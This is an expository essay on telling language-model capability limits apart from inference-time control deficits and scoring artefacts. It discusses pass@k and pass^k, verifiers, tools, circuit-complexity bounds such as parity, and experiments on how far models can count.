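# Whether Language Model Failures on Edge Cases Reflect Capability Limits or Missing Inference-Time Control

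## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The strongest now solve research problems in mathematics but still sometimes get some elementary tasks wrong. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof, made with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). The community around Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, soon declared "full confidence" in it (Slashdot, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026). That same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, including Claude models, on tasks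 that most people solve in a minute or two, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Every model got some of the tasks wrong.

A failure like that may mean that the model cannot do the task, that it can but nothing during the run makes it do so reliably, or that the test scored its answer wrongly. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of what happens between a question and an answer.

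### How a model produces an answer

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers, puts the usual vocabulary at 50 to 200 thousand tokens. An algorithm called byte-pair encoding chooses them by how often they occur. The model itself is a large network of numbers, its weights. It takes in the sequence of tokens and gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

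P(t) = exp(z_t / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here z_t is the score of token t, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only "3" and "2" are serious candidates and "3" scores one point higher. The probability of "3" is then 73 percent at a temperature of 1, 88 percent at 0.5 and 62 percent at 2, and it approaches 100 percent as the temperature approaches zero. The software ordinarily draws one token at random according to these probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

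So the same model can answer the same question differently on a second try. If "2" is the correct answer in this example, the model is wrong on every run at a temperature near zero but right on about a quarter of runs at a temperature of 1. Consistent failure on a question can therefore result from the temperature setting.

Training fixes a language model's weights before the model is run. In the first and longest stage, as *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes it, the network repeatedly predicts the next word of existing text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights each time to make the actual next word more probable. Further stages adjust the weights so that the model follows instructions. An ordinary run does not change the weights, so two runs can differ only in the input text, the random draws, and the software around the model.

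A model's input includes the text it has already written. Each pass through the network does a limited amount of computation, so a model that writes out its reasoning first can do more computation than one that must answer at once. It gets another pass for each token and can use its own intermediate results. Current models mostly write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how much.

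The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the code that developers add around the model to build the prompt, process the answers, call tools such as a code interpreter, and keep track of what has happened so far. The harness can also block tokens that would break a required format, or run the model several times and use a checking program to choose among the answers. Here, "inference-time control" means anything that steers, restricts, checks or corrects the output during a run without changing the weights.

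### Three explanations of a failure

An edge case is an input at the margin of what a model usually handles. It may be a rare or altered version of a familiar task, or it may involve an unusual rule or an unusual combination or number of rules. One example is a well-known riddle with its key condition changed. Kelly and colleagues found models giving the textbook answer to such riddles.

A failure on an edge case reflects a capability limit if the model, with its current weights, almost never produces the right answer, whatever reasonable prompt, sampling method or checks we use. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, give the example of translating into a language that rarely appears in the training data. Rewording the request will not supply vocabulary the model never learned.

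In a control deficit, the model can produce the right answer, but nothing in the run makes it do so reliably. Some of the wrong responses that Kelly and colleagues collected derive the correct result step by step but then give a different final answer. A simple check of the final answer against the working would have caught the error.

A measurement artefact is a recorded failure caused by the scoring, the answer format, or an ambiguous or impossible task. A simple example is a grading script that accepts "4" but rejects "four". Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a subtler one from Hu and Frank's work on grammar. Researchers can ask a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and have it answer 1 or 2, or they can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The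 results differ, and comparing probabilities often gives the better score. A model may distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences quite well but do poorly when it has to answer with a digit.

A failure alone does not show which of these labels applies. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a test of visual tasks, the model GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of 17 tasks at its highest effort setting, while three human participants averaged 96.1 percent. These scores strongly suggest a capability limit but do not establish one, because each task had only five questions and a zero at one setting does not show how the model would do with other prompts or other kinds of help. Newer models have come out since, but their scores could not settle what GPT-5.5 was able to do.

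### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

The best-known elementary failure, miscounting the r's in "strawberry", shows how hard it can be to label a failure. Barolo writes that language models confidently gave the wrong number until recently, and he attributes the error to the tokenizer, because the model never receives the word as a row of letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that if the word arrives as "str", "aw" and "berry", the miscount resembles a limit of perception more than one of thought, and doesn't support a strong conclusion about the model's ability to reason.

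Tokenization is a good reason not to read every silly mistake as a failure of reasoning, but it explains less than people often suppose. Tokens hide letters without destroying the information. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves this in one line by noting that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens, here 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Since the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store a count for every token and add them up. The experimental evidence on whether trained models do anything like this is mixed. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that models which struggle to recognise single letters inside words can still spell those words out accurately. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) finds that models can use knowledge of the characters inside their tokens during a run. In *CharBench* (2025), success at counting depended strongly on how many times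 the letter occurred and less on how the tokenizer had split the word, which suggests that a good part of the trouble lies in the counting.

Published explanations of the strawberry error disagree. Argyle and colleagues list it among tasks beyond the capacity of any language model, but within about a year Barolo was describing it as an error that models made "until recently". In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested small open models that scored close to the one-in-three rate of guessing, although a simple classifier could read the count from the models' internal activations. They attribute the failure to neither missing information nor insufficient size. The test allowed only one pass and a one-token answer, so the low score is weak evidence of how the same models would do if they spelled the word out first.

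### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines need the same distinction. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they had no idea of gravity, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support, so the problem seems to be poor motor control. But removing an obstacle to performance does not always reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax.

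Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without using the word "knowledge", which is itself disputed for language models. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A system can perform well without competence, like a student who cheats, or perform badly despite having it, like a student who panics. Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers apply the distinction to models almost only in one direction, doubting that good scores show competence but accepting bad scores as evidence that it is missing. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, in which human mistakes are excused as performance errors but networks are expected to be near-perfect.

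Besides the demands of the test format, Millière and Rathkopf name two things that can mask a model's competence. One is too little computation before the model answers. They cite an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times. Given a sentence about glow sticks that would not fit into mason jars, the model had to identify which was "too big". It chose the wrong noun after a few repetitions and the right one after more, with the same weights throughout. The other is interference. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic can contain a general method while memorised answers still interfere with it.

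A single success is usually stronger evidence of what a model can do than a single failure is of what it can't. Argyle and colleagues argue that one working demonstration establishes a potential capacity, whereas one failure does not establish its absence. A correct answer requires everything to go right, so a single problem is enough to cause a failure, and that problem may be the prompt. Bowman points to whole categories of mathematics and reasoning problems that models failed until someone added the instruction to "think step by step".

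The asymmetry has limits, however. Bowman adds that one success is weak evidence of a general ability, because a model can repeat an example or a strategy memorised in training. A model can also succeed by luck when there are few possible answers. Guessing among 1, 2 and 3 is right a third of the time, whereas guessing would not produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Repeated failures are evidence that a model lacks an ability, but this evidence builds slowly. The per-item success rate, p, is the probability that the model answers a particular item correctly in a single run. If p is one half, the probability of six independent failures in a row is under 2 percent. If p is one fifth, it is 26 percent, so six failures would not be very surprising from a model that can find the answer.

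### The objection that control is a capability

The whole division faces a serious objection. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) count working memory, inhibitory control (suppressing a habitual response when the situation calls for another) and the ability to switch between rules among the fundamental cognitive skills. They find models weak at inhibitory control and trace the weakness to the architecture and the training. On this view, a model that gives the textbook answer to an altered riddle lacks the ability to suppress that answer, rather than having an intact ability that only needs steering. Since everything a model does unaided follows from its weights, its settings and chance, unreliability is as much a property of the weights as a missing fact is.

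The objection is right about the model on its own. An examiner who marks down a student for copying the wrong line into the answer box is penalizing a real error. But two models with the same unaided score may respond quite differently to the same help, and calling both "incapable" hides that difference. We can measure it by holding the weights fixed, specifying a set of permitted interventions, and testing how each one changes the probability of success, p. The set might include rewording the prompt, allowing more written reasoning, restricting the output format, or drawing ten answers and checking them. If the plain run succeeds unreliably or not at all, and some intervention in the set brings p close to 1, the failure is a control deficit relative to that set. If p stays at or near the level of guessing under all of them, the failure is a capability limit relative to that set. An intervention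 that raises p from 5 to 40 percent fits neither definition well, so reporting those numbers is more useful than choosing a label.

The set should exclude prompts that contain the answer and checkers that have the answer key, because success with either doesn't show that the model has the ability. Tools are harder to classify. A model that writes a line of code to count the r's in "strawberry" will get the right number, but the interpreter does the counting. It seems fair to credit the ability explicitly to the model and its harness together, since the model's own contribution was to write the program. Retraining falls outside the set because it changes the weights, so a retrained model's success doesn't show whether the original could have succeeded.

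If we use the term this way, a verdict of incapacity depends on which interventions people have tried. According to Bowman, GPT-3, a model from 2020, had been broadly available to the public for several months before people discovered that it could reason in written steps. In the meantime, anyone who claimed that it could not solve problems requiring such reasoning could have cited many failed attempts. Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake, which Argyle and colleagues warn against, and keep rewording prompts in search of an improvement that never comes. They cannot tell from failed attempts alone when to stop, because that requires an argument that covers every intervention of a given kind.

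## What each explanation predicts for scaling, decoding, tools and verifiers

### Success over repeated runs

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 items and gets 80 right. It may be able to do 80 of the items and not the other 20, or it may be able to do all 100 but fail each one in about one attempt out of five. Repeating the test a few times will usually show which explanation is correct.

Two measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the share of items that the model solves at least once in k runs, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share that it solves in all k. If the runs are independent and the model solves item i with probability p_i in a single run, then all k runs fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k and all k succeed with probability p_i^k. Averaging over N items gives:

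pass@k = (1/N) Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

pass^k = (1/N) Σ_i p_i^k

Pass@k and pass^k both equal the average score when k = 1. Pass@k is common in code generation, where tests can pick out a working program among the k samples. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, in which an agent has to succeed every time.

Suppose two models both average 80 percent on 100 items. Model A solves the same 80 items on every run and never solves the other 20, so its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 80 percent. Model B solves each item with probability 0.8 on every run. It fails an item four times in a row with probability 0.2^4 = 0.0016, so its pass@4 is 99.8 percent. It succeeds four times in a row with probability 0.8^4 = 0.41, so its pass^4 is 41 percent. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair of models, both averaging 50 percent, to show how much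 information a one-run score leaves out.

Putting the average score of 0.8 straight into the formula also gives Model A a pass@4 of 99.8 percent, which is 20 points too high. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) therefore computes the measures for each item first and averages them afterwards. If a model solves an item in c of n runs, the unbiased estimate of its pass^k is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k). Seven successes in ten runs give a pass^4 of 35/210, or 17 percent. The shortcut of computing 0.7^4 gives 24 percent. This method is too high on average because overestimating the success rate raises its fourth power more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

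Many researchers use pass@k to measure capability and pass^k to measure reliability. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, does this with three runs. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) applies the same distinction to losses in performance. In its example, a model starts out solving nine of ten tasks on every attempt. If it later solves only six, still on every attempt, it has lost capability. If it can still solve all nine but no longer solves any of them on all four attempts, it has lost reliability.

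This reading is fair for Model B, since four runs and a good checker would remove nearly all of its failures. It is premature for the 20 items that Model A never solves. The model may be unable to solve them, but it is also possible that the answer key is wrong, that the prompt leads the model to the same error each time, or that a temperature near zero makes the four runs almost identical. More runs of the same kind will not show which explanation is correct.

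### Changing one thing at a time

The success rate p is a property of the whole setup, including the model. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) points out that a different length limit, answer parser or scorer changes the quantity that p measures. An experimenter can therefore change one part at a time and see whether p changes. The three explanations predict different results for most such changes.

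| Change | Capability limit | Control deficit | Measurement artefact | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Success may appear where the smaller model had none, unless the limit holds at every size | pass@k was already high; single-run success may rise | Failures stay on the same items, and strong models agree on the "wrong" answer | Many runs of the smaller model; each step of the task on its own |
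| Format enforced in decoding | Answers become well formed but stay wrong | Success rises if the lapse was one of form | Failures due to the answer format disappear | The old free-form answers, scored leniently; the guessing rate |
| Tool | Success rises if the tool does the missing operation and the model can use it | Success rises if the tool keeps the run on course | Little change | The same weights and turns, without the tool's results |
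| Verifier choosing among k answers | No gain, because there is no right answer to choose | Success rises towards pass@k | The verifier accepts answers that the scorer rejects | pass@k, measured separately; random guesses with the same verifier |
| Reworded prompt | Success stays at the guessing level | Success varies with the wording | Success rises once the wording is unambiguous | People answering both versions; fresh items for the chosen wording |
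| Same answers, rescored | No change | No change | Recorded success rises | The new scoring applied to answers known to be wrong |

### Larger models

A larger model's success doesn't show what the smaller model could have done, so the evidence has to come from the smaller model's own results on the newly solved items. If the smaller model never solved them, whatever permitted help it received, the added size removed a capability limit. If it solved them occasionally, the added size made an existing ability more reliable. A wrong answer key produces a different pattern, in which better models more consistently give the answer marked incorrect.

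Tasks with many steps can blur this comparison. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a five-step problem on which a model gets each step right with probability 0.3. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or 0.0024, and 128 runs will probably contain no success. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the probability of solving the whole problem rises to 0.168. Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability because the model now solves the problem in about one run in six, when before it almost never did.

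But the old weights would have done better still if a reliable checker had examined each step and the model had been allowed up to ten tries at each. The model would then have passed each step with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or about 0.97, and all five steps with probability about 0.87. The failure is therefore a control deficit if the permitted help includes checking each step, but it looks like a capability limit if the model can only sample whole answers.

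Testing the steps of a task separately can show where a model fails. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, compares performance on the ordinary task, on the task with correct results supplied for earlier steps, and on the task with those results falsified. If the success rate stays low even with correct earlier results, the problem is in the later step itself. Success with correct results supplied helps locate the failure, but it should not count as success on the whole task, because those results are part of the solution.

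Accuracy can also jump when the probability of the right answer has changed little. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, imagines a question with two possible answers and models that always return the more probable one. A retrieved document raises the probability of the right answer from 0.35 to 0.45 in a small model and from 0.49 to 0.55 in a large one. The increase is larger in the small model, but its accuracy stays at zero while the large model's rises from zero to 100 percent. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the small model cannot use the document. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would show the gain in both models.

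### Formats, wordings and scoring

If success rises when the software enforces a format, the earlier failures may reflect a control deficit or a scoring artefact. Rescoring the old free-form answers more leniently helps to separate the two. If those answers turn out to be right, the original scoring was at fault. If they are still wrong and only the constrained answers are right, the constraint changed what the model did. However, when another program has to read the output, a malformed answer is a real failure even if its content is right.

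A format constraint can also raise a model's score when it doesn't know the answers. A model that rambles and scores zero on four-option questions will score about 25 percent once the software forces it to pick a letter, even if it picks at random. Lenient scoring can similarly inflate results. A scorer that accepts any response containing the right number will give credit to a model that correctly derives 12 and then answers 15, even though a control deficit produces exactly this kind of slip.

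Rewording a question has the same ambiguity as changing its format, because the new wording may clarify a badly written question or may steer the model. Having people answer both versions can settle which it did. If they disagree with one another about the original but agree about the new version, the original was ambiguous. If they agree about both, the original was clear and the failure came from the model.

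When experimenters try many wordings, one can also score well by chance. If an item has p of one half and each of 20 equivalent wordings is run ten times, the best wording will score at least 8 out of 10 about two times in three. Experimenters should therefore choose the wording on one set of items and measure its effect on another.

### Tools

A tool can supply an ability that the model lacks. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove this with a problem that requires the m-bit output of a random function, which only the tool can look up. A model without the tool has to guess, and it succeeds with probability 2^−m, which is less than one in a million for 20 bits. They also argue that, with a fixed limit on tokens, some methods are available only to a model that can run code. A short program can check ten million numbers, but a model that wrote out every check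 in words would run out of tokens.

Lin and Xu ran two versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, 256 times on each of 512 hard competition problems. The version with a code interpreter solved 15.4 percent of the 512 problems that the text-only version never solved, and failed on 1.8 percent that the text-only version did solve. But they had trained the tool-using version by reinforcement learning, and they describe the text-only baseline in this comparison simply as Qwen3-8B, so some of the gain may come from training. A cleaner test would run the same weights with and without the interpreter.

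A tool can add an ability or steer one that the model already has. Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, separates these cases by what the system can distinguish and do. Suppose two airline passengers type the same question but hold different tickets, and the right answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. A model that never sees the tickets can be right at most half the time on such pairs, however long it reasons. A tool that looks up the ticket removes that limit. If the ticket is already in the prompt, a search tool that highlights the relevant line only helps the model use information it already has. Both tools might be called "retrieval".

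Emadi adds a third possible source of a retrieval gain, the extra computation used to process the retrieved text. To separate the three, an experimenter can check whether the retrieved facts were in the training data and replace the retrieved text with irrelevant text of the same length.

One way to test the value of a tool's feedback is to withhold it. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests models on writing advanced mathematics in Lean, did this on 72 problems. With all their tools, the models solved between 36 and 45 problems; without any way to run Lean, one model solved 1 and the other 4. The feedback mattered far more than the remaining tools, but it is less clear what it contributed. An error message may catch a slip, or it may supply information about Lean that the model lacked. One way to find out would be to replace the messages with just "accepted" or "rejected".

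When a tool brings no improvement, the result is also ambiguous, because the model may lack either the ability that the tool supplies or the ability to use the tool. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) varied how often coding agents could run their programs, from three times per problem to no limit. Agents that already made progress from the feedback improved with more runs, while those that scored near zero with three runs stayed near zero.

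### Verifiers

Even a perfect verifier cannot raise the final score above pass@k if it only chooses among k answers, because it cannot add a correct one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) notes this limit and calls the difference between pass@k and the score reached the generation-verification gap. With four answers per item, a perfect verifier leaves Model A at 80 percent and raises Model B to 99.8 percent. An imperfect verifier closes only part of Model B's gap.

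This makes a verifier the most useful of the changes for telling a capability limit from a control deficit, as long as it only chooses among the model's answers. If the model also revises its answer using the verifier's comments, those comments may supply missing information, as a tool might. A verifier that brings no gain may be a poor judge, so pass@k needs to be measured separately. On a question with four options, even blind guessing can succeed with a perfect verifier, because trying every option is certain to include the right one.

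### Lucky guesses

A high pass@k means little when there are few possible answers. A model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its pass@10 is 94 percent. Dragoi and colleagues give the example of a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, on which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached a pass@k of 100 percent after 8,192 runs. Uniform guessing among 30 answers would reach 97 percent after 100 runs. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons for this reason.

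*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) gives a simple, rough correction for guessing. Suppose a model can solve a fraction K of the items and guesses on the rest with chance c of being right. Its accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c)/(1 − c). By this estimate, a model that scores 40 percent on four-option questions can solve only 20 percent of them, although its pass@10 would be 95 percent.

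Real guesses are seldom uniform. A model may rule out one option or favour numbers common in textbooks. A stricter comparison scores each question using the answers the model gave to other questions in the set, which preserves the model's answering habits but breaks the link between each answer and its question.

Dragoi and colleagues propose a different remedy, cover@τ, which is the share of items with p of at least τ. Model A covers 80 percent of the items at every τ above zero. Model B covers all of them up to τ = 0.8 and none above it. Uniform guessing among four options covers nothing once τ exceeds 0.25. Dragoi and colleagues also show that pass@k is an average of cover@τ over all τ, weighted by k(1 − τ)^(k−1). The average τ under these weights is 1/(k + 1), or 0.2 for pass@4 and 0.004 for pass@256, so pass@k at large k mostly measures whether the model ever succeeds. A high τ excludes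 lucky guesses, but it also excludes items that the model solves rarely but by sound reasoning. It is therefore better to report both pass@k and cover@τ.

### Between "rarely" and "cannot"

A model can be incapable of a task even when p is above zero. The sampling formula gives every token a positive probability, so unless the software discards unlikely tokens, any answer short enough to write has some chance of appearing, as it would from a program that types at random.

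Published thresholds vary. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if p is below 0.023, as feasible if p is at least 0.125, and as transitional in between. The lower figure is 3/128, from the rule of thumb that if n runs contain no success, p is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. At the upper figure, eight runs contain one success on average. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sets its threshold lower, typically between 0.01 and 0.001.

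The choice of threshold can decide whether a problem counts as within a model's reach. Singh and Singh reanalysed public data with 10,000 runs per problem. On 127 school mathematics problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a success rate above 0.2 on all but one, which it solved 13 times in 10,000. A test with 128 runs would miss those rare successes 85 percent of the time. That problem would be out of the model's reach under Wang and colleagues' threshold, but within reach under a threshold of 0.001. The form of the answer also matters. If the answer is a whole number below a thousand, blind guessing would be right about as often, whereas 13 correct proofs of a hard theorem would be excellent evidence of ability.

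A test with few runs per item also can't reliably predict how many items would be solved with many more runs. Singh and Singh prove that the success counts from n runs per item determine the averages of p, p^2 and so on up to p^n, where p is an item's chance of being solved in one run. But pass@k for a larger k also depends on higher powers. In the four cases they examined, 16 runs per item left the share of items still unsolved after 1,000 runs uncertain by factors ranging from 1.5 to more than 2,600. Testing more items with the same number of runs doesn't remove this uncertainty.

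Whether to say that a model "cannot" do a task or does it "rarely" depends on how easily someone can recognise a right answer. If each run succeeds with probability p, a 95 percent chance of at least one success takes about 3/p runs, which is 23 runs when p is 0.125, about 300 when it is 0.01 and about 3,000 when it is 0.001. If Lean can check every attempt, 3,000 attempts may be practical, and a model that succeeds once in 1,000 runs has a usable ability. If a person has to read each answer, even 300 is a lot. A reasonable working rule is to say "cannot" when p stays below 0.01 with the best help allowed, or below 0.001 where an exact automatic check exists, and also whenever the model succeeds no more often than guessing would. In other cases where the model is not dependable, "rarely" or "unreliably" is more accurate.

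## Proved limits and tasks where success stops at a fixed size

A mathematical proof can show that no prompt will make a model succeed at a task. But the known proofs about language models concern idealized networks, and most cover only what a network can compute before generating any text.

### What one pass can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process their input in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every token's internal representation takes in information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. All the tokens in a layer can do this at the same time, so a longer prompt adds parallel work, but the number of layers still limits how many steps can build on one another.

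Complexity theorists describe such computations with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND and OR. A circuit's depth is its longest path from input to output. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that circuits from a class called TC0 can reproduce a single pass of a transformer. The depth of these circuits stays constant as the input grows, and their size grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. They can count using majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists the result's assumptions: a fixed number of layers, a context length that grows at most polynomially, and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

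A model that writes down intermediate steps gets more passes, and in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much more it can then compute. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), a transformer that may write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist for each such problem, but not that training will find them.

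### Parity

The parity problem is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The answer for 1011 is yes. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so a model must use every bit to answer reliably.

Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves that transformers with "hard" attention, which reads only the highest-scoring position instead of blending information from many, cannot solve parity for long strings. Hahn fixes some of the bits so that they attract the attention, until the output depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Flipping any other unfixed bit changes the right answer but not the output, so the model must get one of the two strings wrong.

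Real models use soft attention, a weighted average over many positions. For these models, Hahn proved the weaker result that changing one of n symbols changes the output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) points out that such a model might still classify every string correctly, but with a probability that approaches one half as strings get longer. At a temperature near zero, this model would always be right, while at a temperature of 1 it would do little better than chance on long strings. The paper constructs transformers that behave this way and repairs them by multiplying the attention scores by log n.

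A single layer is more restricted. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) shows this for one attention layer followed by a rational function (a ratio of polynomials). To compute parity, the number of attention heads, which read the input in parallel, multiplied by the degree of that function must grow in proportion to the string's length. Whether transformers can compute parity therefore depends on the kind of attention, the number of layers and the processing that follows. Writing out intermediate steps makes the problem easy in any case. For 1011, a model can write "odd, odd, even, odd", where each word depends only on the previous word and the next bit.

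### Composing rotations

Parity requires only a count, but in some tasks the order of the steps matters too. He and colleagues used the mathematical group A5, which can be pictured as the 60 orientations of a solid object. The model gets a list of rotations and has to name the final orientation. If the circuit class NC1 is larger than TC0, as is standardly assumed in complexity theory, no transformer answering in one pass can do noticeably better than guessing once the list is long enough.

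He and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Those that wrote the orientation after every rotation solved every length tested, up to 128. When the written steps were replaced with filler, accuracy fell to 1.5 to 1.9 percent, about the same as the 1.7 percent expected from guessing. Networks trained to answer without steps could track about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Limited serial computation is a convincing explanation of the breakdown point in this experiment, because that point rises with the number of layers and disappears when the model writes its steps.

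The same explanation works less well for larger models. When He and colleagues put the task into words for Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, none scored above 3 percent without written reasoning, even on lists of four rotations. The theorem can hardly explain this, since a two-layer network had tracked eight rotations. The Qwen3 models did equally badly on two other groups for which a fixed-depth circuit can be perfectly accurate. On one of those groups, the small networks without steps reached only 25 percent at length 128, because training had not found such a circuit. With full reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 62 percent of the lists of four rotations but only 29 percent of the lists of eight, although written steps are enough in principle for any length.

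A bound proved for inputs of unlimited length seldom explains why a model failed on a short prompt. Such a bound applies only beyond some length, which may depend on the size of the network. At any fixed length, a large enough network could store all the answers, which for parity on 20 bits means about a million entries. Some bounds also rule out only perfect accuracy, so a model might still solve nearly every input. A bound on a single pass does not cover a model that writes out its reasoning, as most now do. Where that bound does apply, it establishes a capability limit only for answering immediately. The same failure may be a control deficit if the permitted help includes written steps.

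### Counting identical items

Theory does not predict how far a model can count when it can write out its reasoning. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured this for 205 models. They gave each model a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were. They started with one item and moved on to longer rows, accepting only the exact number and allowing no tools. A model's counting capacity is the length of the longest row it counts correctly more than half the time.

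Every model with a clear result eventually lost count, at a median of 50 items. The highest capacity was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. The median model failed after 0.045 percent of its context window, the amount of text it can take in. Median capacity rose from 35 for models released in 2023 (only four) to 56 for those released in 2026, while context windows grew about eightyfold. Newer models were not always better, since Claude Opus 4.6 counted to about 620 and Claude Opus 4.7 to only about 157.

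Dai and Fan ran 77 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in capacity was zero. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Sixteen models had used up their token limit while reasoning. Quadrupling the limit for these models raised the median change across all 77 from zero to one item, though ten of the sixteen still showed no clear boundary.

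Models that take images show a similar pattern. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested whether models could count dots exactly. The two strongest models maintained 80 percent accuracy up to about 150 dots, with wide margins of error, while Qwen3-VL-8B maintained it only up to 6.

### What a fixed breakdown point shows

A breakdown like this might mean that small errors accumulate, that the model has no general method for counting, or that it uses up some limited internal resource.

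If a model made independent slips at a constant rate, its accuracy would decline gradually as the number of items grew. With probability e of a slip on each item, it would get the whole count right with probability (1 − e)^n. A capacity of 50 corresponds to an e of about 1.4 percent. Accuracy would then fall to 80 percent at 16 items and to 20 percent at 116, a span of twice the capacity. Dai and Fan found that the decline spanned a median of only about one tenth of the capacity. Claude Fable 5, for example, was at least 80 percent accurate at 313 items and at most 20 percent accurate by 345. This rules out independent slips at a constant rate as the main cause, but not slips that become much more likely as the row gets longer.

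Some evidence suggests that a general counting method is missing. Such a method should work equally well for any symbol, but Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 items separated by commas and only 19 separated by section signs (§). However, these models can apply a rule hundreds of times in a row. Claude Sonnet 5 followed a chain of about 300 links, in which each word pointed to another, and GPT-5.6 Terra, which has a counting capacity of 115, carried out 320 steps of a simple state machine with 97 percent accuracy.

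Dai and Fan suggest that landmarks explain the difference. Each link in a chain has its own name, so a model can write down where it is and find the place again, which it can't do in a row of identical items. The written reasoning fits this account fairly well. In 247 of 697 wrong attempts, the model made a numbered list or a copy of the row that ended in a different place from the original, and reported that endpoint. In 434 attempts, the final answer did not follow from the visible reasoning, although some providers show only a summary of the reasoning.

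The evidence that counting draws on a limited shared resource has weakened. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, an earlier version of the study with 126 model variants, Dai and Fan concluded that models count with a finite set of internal states, much as people count on their fingers. They also reported that reasoning and coding questions competed with counting for the same resource. For the later version, they gave two models a second task while they counted and repeated each test five times. Following a chain of words reduced Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity to 67 percent of normal. A grid puzzle reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's to 81 percent, but a control text of the same length reduced it to 91 percent, and the test could not distinguish the puzzle's effect from the control's. Another task had seemed to cut capacity by about a third in single tests, but the effect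 disappeared when they repeated them. Dai and Fan now treat a shared capacity as a hypothesis.

Models also retain some information about the count past the boundary. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers past its boundary, 32 were exactly 100 too low. When asked for only the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 trials, on rows of up to 479 items. In six models with public weights, a simple readout from the early layers still rose with the true count past the boundary, though less steeply than below it.

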